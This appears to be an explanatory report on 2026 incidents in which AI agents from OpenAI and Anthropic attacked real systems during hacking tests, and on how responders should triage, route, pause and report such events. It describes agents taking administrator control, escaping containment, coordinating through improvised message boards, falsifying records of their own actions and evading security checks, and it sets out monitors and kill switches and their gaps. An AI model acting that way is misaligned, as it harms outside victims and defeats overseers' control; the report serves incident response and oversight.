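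The habit of looking for such channels came at least partly from training. When OpenAI reviewed old training runs, it found one in which an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time on a local social media site that gave it no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had full administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine and changed the time. It received a reward, which makes similar behaviour more likely. This kind of probing became more common over the course of one of the training runs behind the model that drove the Hugging Face attack.

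A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, determine its behaviour, and every copy shares them. A rebuilt server runs the same weights as before. Containing the model took OpenAI much longer than rebuilding the server. By 23 July it had shut down all known work involving that family of models and locked the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. Four days later it had to shut down one more version from the same family, which was still handling a little traffic.

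A model's behaviour depends on its setup as well as its weights. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software used in its products. A customer that cannot retrain a model can therefore still influence its behaviour by changing that setup.

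Instructions can lose their effect during a run, however. Anthropic re-ran Mythos 5 from points near its harmful actions and added a reminder to touch only the systems named in its task. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns after reading it. Without a reminder, it never stopped. A responder who fixes an agent by adding a sentence to its instructions should check that the fix still works later in a long run.

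### Checks a responder can make quickly

A responder cannot study a model's training in the middle of the night, but can often answer five narrower questions from existing records.

On a company's own machines, the chain of programs behind an alert usually shows whether a model controlled the workload. An outside victim has to infer this from behaviour. Elastic's list of signs, drawn from Hugging Face's investigation, includes repeating an action that has already succeeded and following a skilled attack with a malformed command. Test-related phrases in searches can also reveal what an agent is trying to do. Elastic recommends using these signs as context for other evidence, since none is conclusive.

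**Do the alerts coincide with the agent's tool use?** The ROME team identified its agent by matching firewall alerts with records of tool calls. A match is good evidence that the agent was responsible, but the lack of one does not rule it out, because the agent may have left something running. In Elastic's earlier case of the Mac with a tunnel, a background job would have kept the connection going after a restart. The responder should also look for earlier commands that created the program or account behind the alert.

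**Was the action within its instructions?** Answering this requires the user's request, the developer's standing instructions and any company policy that applies. Sometimes nobody has written down a limit. In Anthropic's incidents, the model was told that it had no internet access, but its prompts didn't define which systems it could attack. "You do not have internet access" was a false claim about the environment. Anthropic now asks outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead, which remains a clear prohibition even if someone leaves a connection open. When the instructions don't cover an action, "unclear" is a more useful answer on the ticket than "permitted".

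**Does the transcript show outside text steering the agent?** Responders can check what the agent read shortly before it changed course, such as a file, a web page or a tool's output. If that text contained instructions, they need to find out who wrote them. OpenAI's agents were partly following outside text, but it came from other agents rather than an outside attacker. Filing that as a hijacking would have sent responders looking for a nonexistent intruder.

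An analyst can start with a quick search for the same command or destination on other machines to see whether the behaviour recurs. Matches from unrelated tasks are especially informative. On 8 May, an OpenAI agent that could not complete a spreadsheet task tried to reach the internet through the same package service that agents later used in the hacking test. A port sweep could look like expected behaviour in the hacking test, but nobody had asked the spreadsheet agent to break into anything.

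Staff can also re-run the task in a sealed environment, though this is usually a job for specialists. A few clean reruns prove little. If a model misbehaves in 30% of runs, five reruns will all look clean about 17% of the time.

The answers point towards different causes:

| Cause | Model in control? | Alerts match its tool use? | Within its instructions? | Outside text steering it? | Where it would recur |
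|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside attacker | No | Only by chance | Does not apply | Does not apply | Systems with the same weakness |
| Misconfiguration alone | No | Only by chance | Does not apply | Does not apply | Systems with the same setting |
| Hijacked agent | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Agents that read the same text |
| Agent doing what it was told | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Wherever someone makes the same request |
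| Misaligned agent | Yes | Yes | No | No | Similar tasks, even without the same text |

In the invented case of the overnight tunnel, the process records show that the coding agent started the chain of processes, and its transcript contains the command that opened the tunnel at 02:14. The developer had forbidden outside connections in the request, and the agent read no instruction to make one. These four answers already point to misalignment, and a search of the other 200 machines would show whether it was an isolated case.

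The responder should answer every question, even if an early one seems to settle the matter, because causes can combine, as when an attacker runs their own agent. The table also assumes clear answers, which a long transcript often won't provide. Mythos 5's PyPI run contained 1,881 actions. At about action 82, the model wrote that publishing to the real registry would be wrong, but it published the package there at around action 1,400. Someone who read only the part just before the upload would have missed the most revealing passage. Searching the whole transcript for words like "real" and "allowed" would probably have found it in minutes.

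### How Anthropic changed its classification

Even with the full transcripts, a developer can change its mind about what kind of event occurred. On 30 July, Anthropic described its first three incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and tasks.) It reasoned that it had misled the models by telling them they were offline, so they "arguably reasonably" took real systems for part of a simulation.

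On 31 August, Anthropic wrote that the incidents reflected a failure of operational security and two alignment issues. One was motivated reasoning, in that the models may have interpreted evidence in ways that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. The other was a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. The company considered this assessment preliminary and thought its test setup had contributed.

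The more detailed assessment of 9 September supported the change with experiments on the Mythos 5 transcript. Fresh copies of the model that were shown each command's result in isolation judged 79% of the results to be from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised evidence of real systems in only about 1% of its actions.

The reruns with clearer signs that the internet was real tested whether the mistaken belief explained the behaviour. When these signs were added at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the PyPI plan, the share of reruns in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%, but should have fallen sharply if the model had gone ahead only because it thought nothing was real.

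The model's belief did matter when it was told outright that the host was real. After the researchers added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. The July explanation was therefore partly right, but it overstated how far the model's behavior was an honest mistake.

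The same assessment weakened a tentative sign that newer models behave better. Anthropic had noted in July that its most recent model was the one that stopped when it recognised a real target, but that model usually carried on in reruns, which suggests that the stop was partly luck.

The September classification is not final either. Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning, relied heavily on AI models to grade the results, and had agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks. It also still believed that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. The incidents can still be called alignment failures, because fixing either the isolation or the alignment problem could have prevented the harm. A ticket with room for only one root cause would leave out one of the two.

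The UK AI Security Institute's case gives more support to the revised view. The institute deliberately allowed internet access as standard practice at the time, as Anthropic acknowledged in October, so a connection left open by mistake cannot explain Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions there.

An early label can stay in use after the evidence no longer supports it. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry dated 1 September, attributed the unauthorised access to misconfigured test environments, although Anthropic had named the two alignment issues a day earlier. Anyone counting alignment failures from such entries would have missed these two.

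### Whether to wait for a settled cause

Anthropic found the first three incidents by 24 July and publicly named the alignment issues 38 days later. An organisation that told its safety team only about confirmed misalignment would have waited at least that long to tell it about these incidents. It might never have told it, because the evidence that changed Anthropic's view came from re-running the model and examining its reasoning, which a SOC does not do. The safety team has to know about an event before it can help establish the cause.

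Delay also affects other people running the same model. By 24 July, Anthropic knew that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems during a hacking test. The AI Security Institute's agents began their unsanctioned activity the next day, in a test where Mythos 5 caused most of the trouble. Anthropic's July and August posts do not mention a warning to the institute, and with one day's notice, over a weekend, a warning might not have arrived in time. But a warning that the model had attacked real companies in a hacking test, even with the cause unknown, would have been enough reason to reconsider giving it internet access.

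A safety team that receives every odd event involving an agent will soon have as many harmless alerts as the SOC, so there is some reason to wait until the cause is known. But the checks can reduce the number of harmless alerts without settling the cause. A specialist has good reason to look if a model was in control, the alert matches its tool use and the action was not clearly within its instructions, even if hijacking and misalignment both remain possible.

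### The case for treating these as ordinary incidents

Many security practitioners doubt that security events caused by agents need a new category. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a diary entry for network defenders, calls the escape from OpenAI's test environment a classic containment failure. The attack combined exposed credentials with unknown software flaws, a sequence any defender would recognise, though the operator's speed and autonomy were new. The diary argues that the AI angle "doesn't change the fix", which is to isolate whatever runs code, give each account as little access as possible and make credentials expire quickly.

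The argument is strong because these controls work without anyone having to understand the operator. A server with no route to the internet is equally useless to a thief, a disgruntled employee and a misaligned model. By contrast, Anthropic spent weeks trying to establish a model's motives, with full access to the model, and still found no root cause. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* accordingly recommends judging the incident only by which flaws or missing controls let the attack succeed. Sophos also concludes that security fundamentals still decide the outcome.

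Some of the best evidence for this position comes from OpenAI. The leftover key material that let agents regain administrator rights on 19 July was in a part of the package service that anyone could read without logging in. Tighter access rules would have blocked the agents whatever their motives. OpenAI writes that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions" and that the fundamentals matter as much as ever.

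A new category also has drawbacks. It gives responders one more decision to make during an attack and adds a team that may dispute who is in charge. Most companies that use agents cannot retrain the model anyway. Blaming the model can also excuse a badly secured network or serve as advertising. The SANS diary warns that a company that says its model escaped and hacked a partner is also showing off how capable the model is.

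The practitioners are right about the first hour, since responders don't need to know an agent's motives before disconnecting it. The disagreement is about whether the work is finished once they have closed the connection and replaced the credentials.

OpenAI's two responses before the attack give conflicting evidence on whether agents' security events need a new category. In June, responders allowed a run to continue that ordinary security practice would have been enough to stop. In July, responders followed ordinary practice, yet the agents returned with a different method. Better isolation might have held them longer, but the people repairing the server had not dealt with the reason that agents kept trying to get out.

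Complete isolation would also remove access that many agents need, a limit the diary does not address. Agents are useful largely because they can install software, read web pages and work on live systems. The AI Security Institute's test gave the agent an internet connection by design, and only the agent's own behaviour could keep it away from real people. Sophos similarly points out that when a company uses AI to test its own defences, permission to attack the company's network does not stop the model from attacking a supplier's.

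The usual incident categories also fit agents poorly. Elastic described the Hugging Face attack with the Diamond Model, a standard scheme that sorts an intrusion into adversary, capability, infrastructure and victim. It listed OpenAI's models as the adversary and OpenAI as a victim. SANS has published a warning that most response playbooks assume an attacker who pauses between phases, tires of failure and does not leave invented evidence, none of which can safely be assumed of an agent.

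OpenAI's conclusion that such behaviour does not always fit existing safety or security categories deserves some caution, because the company has an interest in it. Failing to recognise something unprecedented sounds more forgivable than ignoring a port sweep. The failure of the standard remedy in July is better evidence for the conclusion than OpenAI's opinion.

A new category is much less of a burden if responders can add it to an existing one. An incident can be both a server compromise and an agent-originated event, just as a burglary can also be employee theft. The responder would still cut the connection first. With the extra label, they would also know to save the transcript and the model version before rebuilding anything, and to record whether other copies of the model were still running.

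## How to route these events to safety teams

A responder who labels an incident as agent-originated still has to get it to people who study models. An organisation can let its security team decide when to call them, notify both groups automatically whenever an alert involves a model-run workload, or send such alerts to a separate safety queue first.

### Three arrangements compared

The staff time needed depends mostly on how many alerts come from agents. At a hypothetical company, the SOC gets 500 alerts a day, 50 of them from workloads that a model runs. Safety staff there need five minutes to skim a transcript and 30 to read one properly.

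| Arrangement | What the safety team does | Safety staff time per day | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security team decides | Reads one referral a day | 0.5 hours | Analysts never refer the alerts that matter |
| Both teams get a notice | Skims all 50, reads five | 6.7 hours | Each team assumes the other is dealing with it |
| Safety queue comes first | Reads all 50 | 25 hours | A real intruder waits while specialists read |

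Letting the security team decide when to call a safety team takes little extra work and keeps one team in charge. It also works for most alerts, which have nothing to do with a model's tendencies. But it relies on an analyst to recognise the few that do. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders traced a port sweep to agents with an improvised message board but, as far as anyone outside the company knows, didn't call a safety team. More training might help, though an analyst who sees one such case a year will get little practice.

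With automatic notices, the safety team hears of an event without anyone first having to guess its cause. The company must tag the accounts, machines and jobs that its agents use, so that it knows which workloads a model runs. In this example, the work takes close to one full-time post, every day of the week. OpenAI's earlier joint review of its coding agents handled about seven alerts a day. A team that gets 50 notices and finds 49 of them dull may stop opening them. Each ticket should have one named owner, even when two teams can see it, so that responsibility isn't shared.

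With a separate queue, a specialist reads the transcript before anyone has decided that the cause is an intruder or a bad firewall rule. At 25 hours of review a day, the queue needs slightly more than one person on duty at all times, which takes at least four full-time staff before allowing for holidays and sickness. It is also the worst arrangement when an agent has been hijacked or a thief is using an agent's key, because safety staff usually cannot disconnect a machine. Even specialists can make bad decisions. Those who reviewed Anthropic's training environments had their own queue and sometimes dismissed correct flags.

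No one has compared these arrangements in an experiment. The case evidence suggests that automatic notices are best for most organisations, with the security team in charge of containment. The UK's AI Security Institute did roughly this when a security alert reached the people running the test within minutes. If there are too many notices, the company should filter them by severity rather than presumed cause, since the cause is what the first analyst is most likely to get wrong.

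Companies that buy agents but don't develop them need a substitute for a safety team, such as one employee who is allowed to read transcripts and a contact at the developer. The developer may then triage the report again. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists support tickets and external reporting forms among the ways the company may learn of a safety incident, so a customer's warning could start in the same queue as billing questions. It will probably move faster if it includes the model version, the relevant part of the transcript and the limit that the agent broke.

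### OpenAI's plan after the breach

*Deployment corrections* (2023) set out an incident response framework for cases where pre-release checks had failed and a developer had to act on a model already in use. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were still in testing, so OpenAI's responders had to stop research jobs rather than withdraw a product.

OpenAI has separate response plans for AI safety incidents and cybersecurity incidents. Under the safety plan, staff assess whether an event qualifies as a safety incident, set its severity and notify the appropriate teams. But someone must first suspect that the event is a safety incident, and a port sweep or a broken package server looks like a cybersecurity incident.

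In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI announced a misalignment protocol that would become part of the safety plan. It starts with severity triggers: written descriptions of events that staff must escalate, with a set response for each severity level. The examples are attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and getting round a third party's security controls. The triggers are meant to cover security signals as well as model behaviour. The 27 June alert would have matched at least the first two examples, however dangerous the responders thought the event was.

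The protocol will also specify which teams must take part, including security and safety staff, and who has authority over the main decisions, such as pausing or ending the activity, isolating systems, coordinating notices to affected outsiders and approving a restart. Authority to approve a restart matters as much as authority to stop. In July the tests resumed within two days of a security repair that had left the model unchanged, and a safety specialist with a say in the restart could have objected.

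For training runs, OpenAI plans similar thresholds with three possible responses: immediate containment, a correction during the run, or a correction before the next one. In *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in September that the company was also rolling out a new formal process for employees to report safety issues internally. Such a process could have helped the team that noticed the message board in May.

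### The 30-minute rule

As part of its response, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after its transcript monitors flag concerning activity. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. Those staff may end the experiment immediately. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

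In June the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. Under the new rule, it would continue only if somebody showed that nothing was wrong.

Together the two periods could last an hour. On 19 July, that hour would have ended at 13:03 UTC, an hour and 40 minutes before agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43, but an agent can do a lot of damage in an hour.

As OpenAI describes it, the rule applies to alerts from transcript monitors, but the alerts of 27 June and 19 July both came from cybersecurity tools. Unless the promised triggers extend the rule to those tools, alerts about a similar port sweep might still reach only the security staff.

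The other weakness is that the term "false positive" is ambiguous. In the strict sense, the June alert was not a false positive, because the port sweep was real, so the responders would have had to pause. But many analysts also use the term for alerts triggered by real but harmless activity. A responder who used it that way could have cleared the alert within minutes because hacking tests involve port sweeps. OpenAI could fix this by requiring responders to show that the agent's task permitted the action.

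OpenAI has also made stopping a run much faster. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research workloads and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, when a monitor or a person orders a stop, the job's identifier is sent to Control Room, and the software that runs the model rejects the job's next request for output. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache that stores earlier permissions.

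If Control Room fails, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the system refuses all requests from the jobs it covers. This protects against an agent that attacks the off switch. But a fault in one service can also halt OpenAI's frontier research, so engineers will be under pressure to allow exceptions.

Being faster at this stage would not have changed the outcome in June, because the delay was in making the decision. Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, says one of OpenAI's reasons for revising its procedures was an alert that did not lead to the expected stop. A list of every research job and its owner may help routing more than the 35-second cut-off does, because software can use it to recognise that an alert comes from a model's work.

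Most activity never reaches a person. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that come before the human response, in order: probes (small detectors that read a model's internal activations), a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. This saves staff time but uses more computing power. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing during development at 20%. If an early layer wrongly clears a run, the 30-minute period never begins.

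### Anthropic's automatic block

The live classifier that Anthropic built for its cybersecurity evaluations blocks the action and ends the task before any person steps in, so nobody has to decide within half an hour whether to pause.

Stopping a single evaluation task automatically is practical when the task is cheap to repeat. Ending a large training run by mistake would cost much more, which is a good reason to involve a person in that decision.

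An automatic block limits the immediate harm, but staff may dismiss the resulting alert because the classifier has already prevented the action. Anthropic's August post does not specify which person gets the alert, how soon they must respond or who may restart the task. OpenAI's plan is more detailed on these points.

The classifier also depends on a clear boundary around what a test allows. Internet access is a poor warning sign in a test that allows it, as the AI Security Institute's did. For such tests of unreleased models, Anthropic plans to determine with the outside evaluator whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its scope.

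General guidance helps less with these choices. NIST SP 800-61 Revision 3, by Nelson and colleagues, recommends that organisations validate incident reports, set priorities, escalate where necessary and notify the relevant people inside and outside. An agent's security event fits these steps easily. But the guide is voluntary for private companies and leaves them to decide who the relevant people are and what deadlines to set, so a company could follow it closely without mentioning a safety team in its plan.

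The measures differ in how far they have got:

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: severe transcript alerts page security and research staff | In force by 26 August 2026 |
| OpenAI: pause unless staff show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | In force as an expectation by 26 August |
| OpenAI: Control Room stops jobs within 35 seconds | In force for frontier-model research by 10 November; OpenAI was extending it to other research |
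| OpenAI: severity triggers, required teams, authority to stop and restart | Promised in August |
| OpenAI: automatic termination when paged staff do not respond | Under development in August |
| Anthropic: block, end the task, alert a human | In force for internal cybersecurity evaluations by 31 August |
| Anthropic: the modified classifier in high-risk training | Partly in force; a further version planned in August |
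| Anthropic: outside testers run a live monitor and end runs that exceed their scope | A condition for resumed outside cybersecurity evaluations |
| Anthropic: stricter criteria for dismissing flagged training environments | In progress in August |

These dates come from the companies' own accounts, except for the coverage of Control Room, which comes from 凤凰网's summary of OpenAI's announcement. "In force" means a company has adopted the measure. Neither company has published figures on how often responders met the deadline or paused a run.

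### When a pause is worth its cost

Whether to pause depends on three quantities. Let p be the probability that the alert reflects a real event, C the cost of a needless pause, and L the loss that a pause would prevent if the event is real. Letting the run continue costs p × L on average. Pausing costs (1 − p) × C on average, because the pause is needless only if nothing is wrong. Pausing is therefore cheaper when

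p × L > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C ÷ (C + L)

Suppose a needless pause costs $50,000 in idle computers and lost work, and a missed event costs $5 million. The threshold is then 50,000 ÷ 5,050,000, or about 1%. A responder who is 98% sure that an alert is harmless should still pause the run. The threshold changes a great deal with the costs, all of which are invented here:

| Activity | Needless pause | Missed event | Pause when p exceeds |
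|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluation task | $100 | $5 million | 0.002% |
| A set of evaluation runs | $50,000 | $5 million | 1% |
| The same runs, with little access to anything valuable | $50,000 | $500,000 | 9% |
| A large training run | $1 million | $5 million | 17% |

The first row helps explain why Anthropic can let software end a task without asking anyone. The last row explains why a company might want a person to decide, although a large training run could also do more than $5 million of damage.

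L should include only the loss that a pause can still prevent. If agents have already done half the harm by the time of the alert, L in the second row falls to $2.5 million and the threshold rises to about 2%. That is still low, so a late alert is rarely a reason to let a run continue. The formula also assumes an all-or-nothing choice, but a responder can often cut a run's network access while it keeps computing, or save its state and resume it an hour later. Both options reduce C and so justify acting on weaker evidence.

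A company that counts only its own losses will set its threshold for pausing a run too high. Losses can also fall on outsiders, as in July, when Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials because of a test OpenAI was running. If $4.5 million of a $5 million loss would fall on outsiders and the company ignores that share, its threshold rises from 1% to 9%. It would then let a run continue at a 5% risk, even though pausing would be better for everyone taken together.

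### Who estimates the probability

An analyst woken at night cannot tell a 0.5% chance from a 2% chance by judgement alone. The researcher who owns the run knows the most about it but also has the most to lose from a pause. A safety specialist may be biased towards pausing, since other people lose the computing time.

It would be better to set p in advance for each type of alert, using past cases. The safety team could keep the figures, and the run's owner could supply facts without making the decision. New types of alert will have no useful history. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of alerts of a certain type are real, a team needs about 300 investigated alerts of that type with no real event among them. Until it has them, a cautious team would pause the run by default. OpenAI's rule has much the same effect without requiring an estimate of p, because "conclusively" sets a very high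 standard for letting the run continue.

A 1% threshold will also produce many needless pauses. If every paused run were exactly at the threshold, 99 of 100 pauses would be unnecessary. Those 99 would cost $4.95 million in total, and the other would prevent a $5 million loss, so the policy would just about break even. It would seem wrong 99% of the time to the researchers whose work kept stopping.

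The formula treats each pause separately, but needless pauses may make responders less willing to pause later. Suppose a company has five real events a year and responders pause correctly in 90% of them. If frustration with needless pauses lowers that to 60%, the company misses 1.5 more events a year and loses another $7.5 million, the cost of 150 needless pauses. These numbers are also invented, and the evidence is mixed on whether false alarms make people ignore true ones.

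Researchers may also avoid pauses without openly refusing them, by asking for exemptions, splitting a run into pieces that fall under a severity limit, or using a setup that the monitors don't cover. Control Room makes it harder to use an uncovered setup, since a covered job cannot get output without permission. A company can reduce the temptation to avoid pauses by keeping them short and telling the run's owner afterwards what the investigation found. It should also track how often responders decline to pause and why, because a fall in the number of pauses could mean better-behaved models or worse compliance.

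### The 27 June alert, routed again

The port-sweep alert of 27 June is a useful test for a routing plan because the responders found the cause. Some steps in the plan below come from OpenAI's practice or announcements. The steps marked "inference" are based instead on what went wrong in the cases described earlier, and nobody has tested them.

| Step | Owner | Evidence to preserve | Deadline | Close the step when | Basis |
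|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notify both teams | Security on-call | The alert, network logs, job identifiers | At once | A named person in each team has replied | OpenAI pages several teams for severe transcript alerts; including a port sweep is inference |
| Pause the run | The duty lead with authority to stop it | Transcripts, instructions, the run's saved state, the exact model version | 30 minutes | The run has stopped, or staff have shown that its task allowed the sweep and the messages | OpenAI's 30-minute rule; the test about the task is inference |
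| Secure the package service | Security team | A copy of its storage, its accounts and its access records | Four hours | No unexplained account or code remains on any copy of the service | OpenAI took similar steps on 5 July; the earlier date and the deadline are inference |
| Look for outside effects | Security team, with legal staff | Records of connections to outside addresses | One day | Staff have notified affected outsiders, or recorded why there are none | OpenAI plans to assign authority over notices; the deadline is inference |
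| Explain the behaviour | Safety team | The agents' messages and the reasoning around them | Two working days | The team has a written account of what the agents wanted and whether their task allowed it | Inference |
| Search other runs | Safety team | The search terms and the number of runs searched | One week | The search finds the cases already known, and staff have reviewed the new ones | Inference |
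| Approve the restart | One security lead and one safety lead | Their written reasons | None | Both have signed, after a trial in a sealed environment | OpenAI plans to assign this authority; two signatures and the trial are inference |

OpenAI has not published the time of the 27 June alert. Agents first ran their own code on the package server at 04:55 UTC on 29 June. Even if the alert came just before midnight UTC, a pause an hour later would have been about 28 hours before that.

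A responder securing the service would probably have found more than the message board. The evening before, between 20:15 and 20:37, agents had gained administrator rights and created two accounts. One was named "karchive7dee-admin", which somebody listing the administrators might well have questioned. The closure test covers every copy of the service because agents had also been exchanging messages on a second copy since 17 June, and cleaning only the first would have left them a way to communicate.

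The safety team's search could have found that agents first wrote a file to the service on 20 April, left their first note on 12 May and reached the internet on 26 May. If someone had also sent one message asking other teams whether they had noticed similar behaviour, the search might have led to the colleagues who saw the board in late May. The responders could then have learned that the behaviour was a month old and not confined to hacking tests.

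The full process would take perhaps 40 hours of staff time, which is manageable for one alert but not for a hundred a month. If port sweeps are routine in hacking tests, the process should start only when an agent scans machines outside its assigned target or contacts other agents without permission. Software could check the first condition if each task came with a list of its targets. To check the second, a person or a monitor has to read the messages.

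The plan might still have failed if a safety specialist had found the notes amusing, accepted that the agents were only sharing files, and approved the restart. The trial in a sealed environment is meant to guard against that by giving the model another chance to build a message board while people are watching.

### Whom to tell outside the company

How an event is classified also affects which authorities a developer must notify. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

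The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. The first two are tampering with or theft of a model's weights, and loss of control of a model, but only if they cause death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. None of the incidents in the summer of 2026 came close to that scale. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

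Only the last kind could plausibly cover the Hugging Face case. ExploitGym was an evaluation, but its designers wanted to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI. Some agents falsified records of their own actions, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that they evaded automated security checks at both companies. Lawyers could still dispute whether this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The facts they would need are in the transcripts, so the question may never come up if a responder files the event as a server compromise.

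OpenAI's governance framework leaves the same gap. Its safety plan covers critical safety incidents under the California law, while its cybersecurity plan "may cover certain cybersecurity incidents that are reportable". An event handled under the cybersecurity plan therefore also needs to be checked against the safety definitions. That check should happen when the safety team is notified, because waiting until the cause is known could use up much of the 15 days.

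New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has a shorter deadline. With the amendments agreed at that time, large developers will have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it has occurred. The Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Because the 72 hours start only once a company makes that determination, it has a reason to delay making it. To guard against that, a ticket should record when each team first learned the relevant facts.

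Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI's framework follows, sets more exact deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm, such as to health or property. The same break-in by an agent could fall under the five-day or the 15-day limit, depending on whether staff record it as a cybersecurity breach or as damage to property.

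The three laws also treat unreleased models differently:

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Models that never reach the market |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Covered, if training used enough computing power |
| RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Probably covered, since its final terms follow California's closely |
| Article 55 | In force | Generally not covered |

SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model, even if the model isn't on sale. Article 55 duties apply once a provider places a model on the EU market, as The Next Web points out, and the research model that drove the Hugging Face attack was never released there. A European authority could therefore hear about a minor failure in a product but not about a serious attack by a prototype.

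The exclusion may be narrower than it looks. GPT-5.6 Sol also played a smaller part in the attack, and one of its agents copied private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. OpenAI describes GPT-5.6 as commercially available, although the version under test ran with fewer safeguards. If the law treats the two versions as one model, Article 55 could apply because of Sol's involvement. A recital to the Act also exempts purely internal use only if it does not affect the rights of people in the EU, which is hard to guarantee once an agent is on the open internet. Both readings are inferences, and no court has ruled on them.

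*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends that policymakers govern internal deployment. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants a law that makes companies publish what their engineers asked for and what the agents did. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

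Investigators may demand evidence even where no law requires a report. Fifteen US states told OpenAI to preserve its documents after the breach, and Alabama's attorney general later sent a subpoena. If a responder rebuilds a server or deletes a run without keeping a copy, the company may not be able to answer such a demand or show that it handled the alert properly.
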